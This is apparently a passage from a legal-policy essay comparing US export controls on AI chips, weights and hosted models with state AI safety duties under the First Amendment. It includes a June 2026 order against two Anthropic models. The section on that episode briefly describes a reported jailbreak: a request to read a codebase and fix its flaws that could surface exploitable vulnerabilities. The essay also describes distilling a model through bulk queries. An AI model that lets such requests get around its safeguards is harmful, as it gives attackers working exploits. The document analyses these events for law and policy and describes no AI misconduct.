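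WilmerHale more persuasively questions whether BIS has the legal authority for this rule. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now relies on its power over the chips themselves, but a data centre could argue in court that the agency is regulating a service. A challenger who offered this rule as an alternative to a safety law would therefore be relying on a control that a court might strike down.

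BIS argues that the restriction is not entirely new, because the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" based in China already covered some rentals. The *Toaster* article takes this to mean that BIS considers all such rentals to have been illegal since 2023. The passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) is narrower than that reading. It gives two examples, a Chinese company that was the purchaser and one that used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

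The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Other law firms list only the first five countries, probably because the UAE was already in a country group that needed licences before the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restored those older requirements.

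Chip factories also face tighter rules. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and it has now removed some of the ways a factory can do so when the chip's designer is from China or one of several other countries. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have a foreign factory make AI chips it has designed.

### What is controlled today

As of early December 2026, the position is as follows:

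- **Advanced chips and servers for China and other restricted countries:** exporters need a licence. BIS reviews H200-class chips for China case by case.
- **The same items for companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country:** exporters need a licence wherever the company takes delivery.
- **The same items for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil:** exporters need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned and they report the sale.
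- **Remote computing:** suppliers and foreign data centres need a licence if Chinese or other restricted companies get more than 12,000,000 TPP. A data centre in Ohio seems to be outside this rule, because nobody exports its chips.
- **Chip production:** BIS also controls chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory, and some chips that foreign factories make for designers it has not approved.
- **Closed model weights:** there is no general listing. The ordinary limits on embargoed countries, the Entity List and weapons programmes still apply, and BIS can require a licence from a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.
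- **Published model weights:** they are outside the EAR, whatever the model can do.

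## What happened when Commerce put export controls on two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. BIS had sent such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes, but the government had never enforced an export control on access to an AI model. Americans as well as foreigners lost access to both models because of the order, and anyone who proposes export controls as a milder alternative to a safety law has to account for that.

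### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Commerce's export control order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble.

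The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic then needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. The regulations define foreign persons as people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the US, and organisations not incorporated there. The requirement therefore covered some of Anthropic's own employees. It also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

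The order did not bar Americans from using the two models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The government relaxed the order after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but the letter did not address Fable 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter.

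On the day of the second letter, another AI developer announced that it would release its new models to a small group of partners first. The government had asked it to do this without imposing a licence requirement.

By contrast, an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the first letter had directed agencies to design a voluntary system for testing frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

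### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

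Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already publicly known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same problem. It also complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

These accounts are partly compatible. A model that finds a program's flaws in order to repair them also shows an attacker where they are, so an innocent-looking request could have defeated a safeguard against hacking. The accounts differ mainly on how dangerous the results were. In late July, Rasser wrote that the technical details were still unclear and that it was also unclear whether anyone independent had checked them.

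Rasser calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic, which would give Amazon a motive to exaggerate. But Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

### The authority Commerce cited

The government did not publish the first letter, but Bloomberg did, on 16 June. Commerce relied on two provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA** lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
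- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second choice odd because the section is about a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person, and because Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Mayer Brown thinks press reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use the models, but it also considers a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented.

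Commerce also had to show that the models were something it could control. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce named no such item. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996 and was not written with language models in mind.

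The diffusion rule's entry for model weights, 4E091, would not have solved the problem even if BIS had enforced it, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

### Does a prompt export a model?

Commerce treated prompting a hosted model as an export, even though the user receives only the model's answers. When the user was a foreign national inside the United States, Commerce treated it as a deemed export.

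A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a person who briefly sees an item has not necessarily received a release of the technology in it. Potential access is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. By this standard, a customer who asks Fable 5 to draft a contract has received a contract but learned almost nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

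BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website after the June letter. An agency can change its interpretation, but companies would normally expect it to do so publicly, and Commerce made this change in a confidential letter to one firm.

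The government's best reply is that users can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way. If users can extract a model's important abilities from its answers, giving them access may amount to slowly releasing the technology.

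Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the regulations, though distillation may be a more practical threat than reverse engineering. But distillation takes a great many queries, so it would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

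Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the difficulty about release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But Commerce restricted the models, not a category of answers, and most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify the whole ban this way, Rozenshtein explains, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

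Commerce had a much better case for restricting access to the weights by Anthropic's foreign employees. Weights are the technology itself, and an employee who works with them directly has probably received a release. Such a control would not have affected ordinary users. But Rozenshtein points out that it might have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

Anthropic might also have argued that the models were already public. According to Harvard Law Review, section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes published material from the regulations, gave the company a plausible defence. This seems doubtful, because the public could query the models but could not obtain or redistribute them.

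### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items already subject to the EAR. If it became law, the government would no longer need to argue that a user in Toronto who sends a prompt to a server in Virginia has received an export.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June. The bill is reasonable evidence of what legislators believed, but courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. BIS's November rule on rented computing power is also some evidence that it lacked the power, because the agency relied instead on its authority over exported chips.

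Even under the bill, Commerce would still have had to show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were controlled items, and to explain why a provision about military intelligence in particular countries justified the June letter's worldwide rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary listing in its category for items not yet classified elsewhere, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models were likely to be restricted.

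### The Berman Amendment

The President can also restrict dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) after declaring a national emergency. But the Berman Amendment to that act bars the President from using it to control "informational materials", such as books and films.

The Berman Amendment's exemption for informational materials limits the powers granted by IEEPA, which Commerce did not invoke. ECRA, a separate statute, has no equivalent clause. Although a language model's answers look a lot like informational materials, and perhaps the model does too, the exemption therefore does not apply. Bernstein argued for the exemption in 1997 and failed, even though the encryption rules then rested on emergency powers.

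Under the statute Commerce chose, the government would have to prove that a prompt is an export. It would not have to prove this under IEEPA, which the Treasury Department already uses to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia, but it would face the Berman Amendment. Harvard Law Review considers other difficulties with using IEEPA. Treasury has no counterpart to the "is informed" letter, and the existing emergency order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, is aimed at imports from foreign adversaries. Neither statute clearly supports an order to stop foreigners from using an American chatbot.

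### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Legion, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, so it would still have been harmed even if Anthropic had found a way to restore access for Americans. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside.

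Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute the government could cite. In case the government fell back on IEEPA, Legion invoked the Berman Amendment and claimed that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Rasser considers this the most consequential argument because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the President's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that a temporary order to one company is much narrower than a tariff on most of the world's goods. Legion could respond that the theory behind the order would give Commerce power over almost every online AI service.

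Neither Harvard Law Review nor Rasser mentions a First Amendment claim in describing the complaint. The complaint addresses speech through the Berman Amendment, which protects the exchange of information by limiting a statute. A practical reason to argue this way is that a court could set aside the order as outside Commerce's authority without deciding whether a language model is speech.

Fable 5 became available again a week after Legion sued, which ended the harm that an injunction would have aimed to stop. Courts usually dismiss a case when they have nothing left to order, unless the government might well do the same thing again. The lawsuit is therefore a poor precedent for a challenger who argues that the government may lawfully control access to hosted models, or for a state that defends its safety law by arguing the opposite.

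### The free-speech objection

EFF made the First Amendment argument directly. It contended that people need software tools such as language models in order to express themselves, and that restricting these tools raises the same concerns as the encryption controls of the 1990s. It objected particularly that officials had imposed the restriction on their own, without clear and fair standards, and had left other models with similar hacking abilities alone. (EFF calls the letter an executive order, which is wrong but does not affect its argument.)

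A court would first ask whose speech the order restricted. Anthropic was not trying to publish its weights, so an American who had been using Fable 5 to research and write, and who lost access overnight, would have a stronger claim. The government would reply that it had restricted only foreign persons and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone else. That reply is weak if Anthropic had no other way to comply at short notice, and Anthropic said it had none.

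As EFF complains, officials acted without published criteria, and the lack of clear criteria was one of the problems with the licensing system in *Bernstein*. This complaint does not depend on how much speech the order suppressed or on EFF's view of code. Rozenshtein, who denies that there is a general First Amendment right to distribute weights, also describes the June order as standardless.

EFF has weaker support for its claim that nothing about Mythos was dangerous enough to justify special treatment. It offers no test results, and Anthropic itself had limited access to the Mythos models because of what they could do. But EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation, provided the rules are no more burdensome than necessary.

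Rasser draws a different lesson from the same events and wants Congress to create an agency that reviews frontier models for 30 days before release. For an acute threat, the agency could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order, with a written decision due within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, and only a severe threat would lead to an emergency order. Rasser is thus proposing a domestic safety duty to correct an export control that went too far, which is the reverse of the challenger's argument.

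### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Many observers suspected that the June letter was meant to punish Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order.

That dispute began when the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the refusal, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with the company.

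Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She applied the usual test for retaliation, which required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway.

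The government's entire justification for the three measures was a four-page memo, written after two of them. In it, an official cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for distrust and warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded in effect that Anthropic had no means of doing so. The day after the designation, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

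Lin also found that Hegseth had violated the statute he relied on. The statute required him to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and the record did not show that anyone had considered any. This requirement resembles the less-restrictive-alternative test in First Amendment cases, except that Congress wrote this one into the statute. Lin vacated the designation, issued a permanent injunction, and refused the government even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

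A month later, another court reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive. The department had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that act go to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The majority also left it to the President and the Secretary to balance the competing security risks.

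On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled. Lin's finding of retaliation is significant, but it comes from a trial court, and an appeals court has disagreed with its view of the facts.

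Neither court ruled on the June letter, and a retaliation claim against Commerce would be harder to win because Commerce had a security report from an outside company and relaxed its order within two weeks. But Anthropic would not have to argue that its models are speech. It would need to show only that officials acted because of what the company had said. Any government that restricts one named company by letter risks this kind of claim. The risk is much lower for a state safety law that applies the same duties to every large developer.

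## Do export controls restrict less speech than domestic safety duties?

Premise 3, that export controls restrict less speech than a domestic safety duty, is true for some pairs of measures. But the June 2026 order left Fable 5's users without the model for 18 days, and none of the three state safety laws gives an official the power to do that. The measures have to be compared individually, because a rule about shipping chips has little in common with a rule about who may use a chatbot.

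Courts assess a burden on speech by asking practical questions, such as who loses the chance to say or read something, whether the loss is total, and whether anyone needs an official's permission first. The table compares three export controls and three domestic duties on these questions. No US law imposes the last duty, so its row describes a law like the one Amodei proposed.

| Measure | What it restricts | Before or after the fact | Who loses speech or access | Official discretion | Judicial review |
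|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control | Shipping hardware | Before | Foreign buyers lose computing power | Wide, within published technical thresholds | Very limited |
| Control on weights | Giving weights to foreign persons | Before | Foreign recipients, including colleagues in the US; everyone, if publication needs a licence | Wide | Very limited, apart from constitutional claims |
| Control on access to a hosted model | Letting foreign persons use the model | Before use, though it can come after release | Foreign users, and Americans if the developer cannot tell them apart | Very wide if imposed by letter | Very limited, apart from constitutional claims |
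| Disclosure duty | The developer's choice to stay silent | Some reports are due by release, others after an incident; nobody has to approve them | Nobody loses access; the developer has to speak | Little | Ordinary courts |
| Audit duty | The privacy of internal records | After, once a year | Nobody loses access; the developer opens its files and publishes a summary | Little, since a private auditor does the checking | Ordinary courts |
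| Pre-deployment approval | Releasing the model | Before | The developer and every user, if the answer is no | Depends on how precisely the law defines danger | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless Congress limits it |

### Are chips like ink and paper?

A chip control could burden speech even though selling a chip expresses nothing. Ink and paper express nothing either, yet the Supreme Court struck down a tax on them under the First Amendment.

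Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax, but in 1971 it began to tax the paper and ink that publications used. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publication used in a year, so only 11 publishers owed anything for that year. One of them, the Star Tribune company, paid $608,634, about two-thirds of the total collected. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the tax down because it applied only to the press and, within the press, fell on a handful of large publishers. The Court did not require proof that legislators wanted to punish the newspaper, and nobody had shown that they did.

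An AI developer could argue that it needs chips as a newspaper needs ink. The best answer comes from a bookshop case decided three years later. A sheriff's deputy had seen sexual acts and offers of prostitution in an adult bookshop in Kenmore, New York, and a state health law provided for closing a building used this way for a year. New York's highest court refused to allow the closure because the state could get a court order against the sexual conduct without stopping the sale of books.

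In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the shop had no right to make this argument from a less restrictive alternative. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that every penalty affects speech somehow. Paying damages, for example, leaves a person less money for political advertising. The First Amendment applies only if expressive conduct provoked the penalty, or if the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax did.

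Justice Harry Blackmun objected in dissent that the U.S. Supreme Court had never before let a state suppress speech without justification just because it used a general law. His worry is reasonable, since closing a bookshop for a year prevents many book sales at that address. But his view lost, and it would be hard to apply to chips because almost any economic rule affects some speaker.

Chip controls are much more like the health law than the ink tax. BIS defines the chips by their performance, so the same licence requirement applies whether a buyer in Shanghai wants to train a chatbot or design drugs. An American developer can buy as many chips as it likes for use in the United States. The part of the rules most like Minnesota's tax is the exemption for recommendation systems in the November 2026 rule, which distinguishes between uses of computing power. But the customers it affects are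 Chinese and other restricted companies, which would have trouble claiming First Amendment rights at all.

A chip rule could still violate the First Amendment if officials used it to target someone for their speech. In her *Arcara* concurrence, O'Connor agreed that arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation raises no free-speech question, but thought a city would raise one if it used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop because it sold indecent books. By the same reasoning, BIS could not refuse chip licences to an American company's overseas data centres because the company had criticised the President. The objection would apply to that decision rather than to chip controls in general.

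So premise 3 holds for chips. *Minneapolis Star* also supports the challenger. Minnesota argued that its ink tax favoured newspapers because it applied to the cost of their materials rather than the price of the finished paper. The Court still treated a tax on businesses generally as the better alternative. A measure can therefore be less restrictive under the First Amendment even if it costs more money, so chipmakers' lost sales would not count against the challenger.

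### Using *Minneapolis Star* against the safety laws

A developer could also cite *Minneapolis Star* against the domestic duties. Under that decision, newspapers must obey antitrust law, labour law and subpoenas because these apply to everyone. The state AI laws, by contrast, apply only to companies that train the largest models, and their heaviest duties fall on the few with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold that looks a little like Minnesota's $100,000 exemption.

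The states have a better explanation than Minnesota had. The U.S. Supreme Court left room for different treatment if some special characteristic of the press justified it, and the states can argue that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is more dangerous than a smaller one. The revenue threshold would be harder to justify this way, because a company's lower revenue does not make its model safer. The states can say that smaller companies would struggle with the paperwork, but Minnesota made a similar argument about fairness and lost.

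New York's law also requires a large developer to file its disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before deploying a frontier model. A footnote in *Minneapolis Star* describes older cases in which towns demanded a flat tax from people selling religious literature. The Court called this a form of prior restraint because payment was a condition of speaking. But it stressed that those taxes were unrelated to the speaker's income or the cost of running a valid regulatory scheme. New York's charge pays for the regulator, so it would probably survive a challenge based on those cases.

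The opinion also suggests that judges may struggle to rank burdens. The Court declined to ask whether the ink tax cost newspapers less than a sales tax would have, because courts are "poorly equipped to evaluate with precision the relative burdens" of taxes. Those burdens could at least be stated in dollars, whereas a compulsory report and a refused licence have no common unit. This point has limits, because the Court's doubts worked in the speaker's favour, and it added that it could compare two taxes of the same kind at different rates. A judge could easily see that a chip control burdens less speech than a compulsory report, but a licence requirement for model weights is harder to rank.

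### What a licence for weights can forbid

A developer that has to publish a safety report can still release its model and write whatever else it likes about the model, including criticism of the report. But it has to say things it would prefer to keep to itself, and where the report calls for judgment, the developer has a real First Amendment interest.

A licence requirement can stop a developer from sharing model weights. The recipient never gets them if an official refuses the licence, and has to go without them during any delay, which was Judge Fletcher's main concern about the encryption licences in *Bernstein*. But a developer that files a bad safety report is penalised afterwards and can contest the penalty.

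The licence requirement also applies inside American workplaces. Suppose a company lets a research group in Boston study its unpublished weights, and the group consists of two Americans, a doctoral student from India and a visitor from Brazil. If the control follows the usual rule on deemed exports, the company needs a licence before the student or the visitor may open the file. Without one, the four may be unable to write the paper together, because two of them can't check the work. A duty to publish a safety report has no comparable effect on who may work together.

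Such cases would be common. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the US AI workforce in key technical fields, and recommends that laboratories adopt technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, a laboratory can employ foreign researchers and still obey export law, but it has to screen its staff, train them in export law, log what they do with its internal models and have its compliance audited regularly. A company that proposes export controls as a milder alternative to a yearly safety audit could therefore still have to arrange regular audits.

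The challenger could propose a control without the deemed-export part, and *Playboy* suggests that a court may consider improved versions of an alternative. Dropping that part would remove the burden on the Boston group, but it would also let a foreign employee in California work with the weights freely, which is one of the risks that deemed-export rules exist to prevent.

The effect on open release is less certain. Published weights fall outside the EAR, so a developer needs no licence to post its weights for everyone. But a developer that wants a few outside researchers to test the model before publication would need a licence to send them the weights privately if any of them is foreign. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so an honest mistake is no defence. A small research group without an export lawyer might decide that releasing the model is not worth the trouble.

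The exclusion could also encourage publication, since developers can avoid licensing by publishing their weights. Nobody had to comply with the 2025 control on weights, so there is no evidence about which effect would be larger. If BIS instead required a licence to publish weights, as it does for some gun-printing files, the requirement would clearly deter publication.

### When does the developer keep its American audience?

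The best argument for treating export controls as the milder measure is that they let a company reach its domestic audience. An American company that cannot send its weights to Brazil can still send them to customers in Texas, while a domestic ban would stop both.

The claim that export controls restrict less speech holds for private transfers of closed weights between American organisations. If a developer in Virginia licenses its model to a hospital chain in Ohio, it knows who the customer is, and a contract can settle which employees may handle the file. An export control would require some paperwork and might prevent a few foreign engineers from helping, while an approval law could stop the whole transaction.

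The reply fails for open-weight models, because people abroad can access anything on a public website. Requiring a licence to post weights would in effect require domestic approval to publish them.

Hosted models fall in between, since the company controls the server and can in theory check every user. R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, says this is hard in practice because people sign up with an email address, aren't asked their nationality, and can disguise their location with a cheap commercial service. An American user can also forward the answers to anyone. Officials can track physical goods by serial number and visit the site where a chip is supposed to be.

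R Street says the deemed-export provision made it "completely impossible" for Anthropic to comply. This overstates the problem, because with more time the company could have checked its users' citizenship.

A narrower control would cover only dangerous answers, such as instructions for building a controlled weapon. Americans and most foreigners would keep their access. Just Security argues that existing law already works this way, because the definition of controlled technical information does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers ordinary questions about military items. An expert thought the military export rules would probably cover at least one category of answer from each model. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so this shows only that the models discuss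 these subjects.

Even this narrower control would be hard to apply without blocking lawful speech. An expert may need hours to classify an answer, and must also know the user's nationality, the user's location, and whether the information was already public. A model has to respond in seconds, and its developer is strictly liable for mistakes. The developer's safest course is to refuse many harmless questions from engineers and students, including Americans.

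### Foreign listeners and foreign speakers

The comparison also depends on whose speech a court counts. If an export control restricts the speech of a laboratory in Paris, an American court may give that restriction no weight.

The leading case on the free-speech rights of foreign organisations abroad is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc* (2020). In 2003 Congress required organisations that wanted money for fighting HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2013 that this condition violated the free-speech rights of American organisations. The same groups then sought to protect their foreign affiliates, but in the 2020 case the Court ruled against them by five votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that foreign citizens and organisations outside US territory have no rights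 under the Constitution, and that the American groups could not "export their own First Amendment rights" to their affiliates.

This makes export controls look milder than they would if we simply counted the people affected. A laboratory in Paris that cannot obtain an American model's weights has no First Amendment claim, and neither does a company in Shanghai that cannot obtain chips. The Court also treats separately incorporated companies as separate legal persons, so an American developer's London subsidiary would have no claim of its own for work in London.

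But the ruling leaves most of the burdens described above in place. The Indian student in Boston is inside the United States, and the Court acknowledged that foreign citizens there may have certain constitutional rights, though it did not say how far their right to speak goes. An American developer also has its own rights, and the Court did not consider whether it loses them when the audience is abroad. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court applied the First Amendment to Americans who wanted to advise groups in Turkey and Sri Lanka, though it ruled against them.

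Americans also have a right to receive speech from abroad. Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" and destroyed it unless the addressee returned a reply card within 20 days. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, this was the first time the Court had struck down a federal statute under the speech and press clauses, and the first time it had recognised a right to receive information.

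The burden in *Lamont* was tiny, since Lamont only had to return a card. The Court thought even this would frighten some readers, such as schoolteachers without tenure, who would not want the government to know what they read. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that the government must use the least intrusive rule that is adequate. The Post Office already let people refuse mail they found offensive, so it did not need to hold back mail for everyone else. He left open whether the foreign senders had any rights.

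*Lamont* was about mail entering the country, while export controls restrict what leaves it, so the case doesn't protect the Paris laboratory. It is more useful to Americans who lose access to a hosted model because the company cannot tell them from foreigners. If the model's answers count as speech, these Americans can claim a right to receive them. *Lamont* also weakens the suggestion that the company should check every user's nationality, because Americans would then have to identify themselves before they could read the answers.

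The government would have good arguments for a nationality check. The check would apply regardless of the question asked, whereas the Post Office targeted one kind of political opinion. The company would keep the records, though officials might demand to see them. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court accepted that adults may have to prove their age before seeing certain material. A nationality check would probably survive, but it would still burden American readers, while a disclosure duty would not.

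### What a court can review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. A company can challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

The *Administrative procedure* section of the U.S. Code (2024), which is part of ECRA, exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Its two exceptions concern hearings on penalties. A company that BIS punishes for breaking a rule therefore gets more procedural protection than one that is refused a licence.

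Congress first adopted the exemption in 1949, partly because it thought that export controls would be temporary. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies operate, examined the exemption in an export statute that preceded ECRA. ACUS found that licensing decisions were "final and unreviewable", and that exporters often received uninformative reasons for a refusal. It recommended repeal, and thought that judges could check many legal and factual points while still giving the department great latitude on foreign policy. Congress still included the exemption in ECRA in 2018.

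In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice meant to exempt trade matters more broadly from the Administrative Procedure Act by treating them as part of the government's foreign affairs function. In Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), lawyers said courts would decide for themselves how far that function extends. One former official expected the notice to have little immediate effect on export control rules. That seems right, since BIS can rely on the text of a statute and does not need the Secretary's opinion.

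Some lawsuits remain possible. Judges heard the First Amendment claims in the encryption cases despite the limits on reviewing individual licences, and Legion LegalTech argued that the June order exceeded every statute the government could cite. But a developer mostly cannot ask a judge whether BIS weighed the evidence sensibly.

The lack of judicial review doesn't affect premise 3 for chips, because losing an export licence stops a chipmaker from making a sale, not from speaking. It does matter for model weights if they are speech, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) comes close to creating, by design, the unreviewable licensing that Judge Fletcher objected to in *Bernstein*. By contrast, a state that penalises a developer for failing to file a report can expect to have to defend the penalty in court.

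The June export order gave officials a great deal of discretion with little review. The technology newsletter *Out of Control* opposes an "FDA for AI", an agency that would license models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. But its article *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that the export order was worse, because a few officials acted on concerns they did not explain. It compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk. The newsletter opposes both measures, so it has no obvious reason to favor licensing. But its criticism applies to an order sent by letter, and a published export rule with technical thresholds would avoid much of it.

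### Which controls are milder than which duties?

The table below compares each export control with each domestic duty. "Milder" means that the export control burdens less speech than the duty does.

| | Disclosure duty | Audit duty | Pre-deployment approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control | Milder | Milder | Milder |
| Control on closed weights | Heavier if weights are speech | Heavier if weights are speech | Milder |
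| Control on publishing weights | Heavier if weights are speech | Heavier if weights are speech | About as heavy |
| Control on hosted access | Heavier | Heavier | Milder only if Americans keep their access |

An export control on weights restricts less speech than a disclosure duty only if weights are not speech. A developer that makes this argument faces the coverage dilemma again if it also wants to defend its right to publish weights, because that defense treats them as speech.

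An audit is close to a disclosure duty, but a developer can also object that Illinois makes it publish a summary of the auditor's findings. The Supreme Court has sometimes protected speakers whom a state forced to carry another person's message. The objection is fairly weak, because the auditor checks compliance with the law and does not write about politics, and the company can publish a reply. Even if a court took the objection seriously, nobody would lose access to a model because of an audit.

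Export controls on closed weights restrict more speech than a disclosure duty but less than a refused approval. A licence requirement can keep the weights from foreign recipients and from some people working in the United States. A disclosure duty adds to what the public can read and takes no model away. If an agency refuses to approve a model, nobody can use it, including Americans who wanted it for ordinary writing and research.

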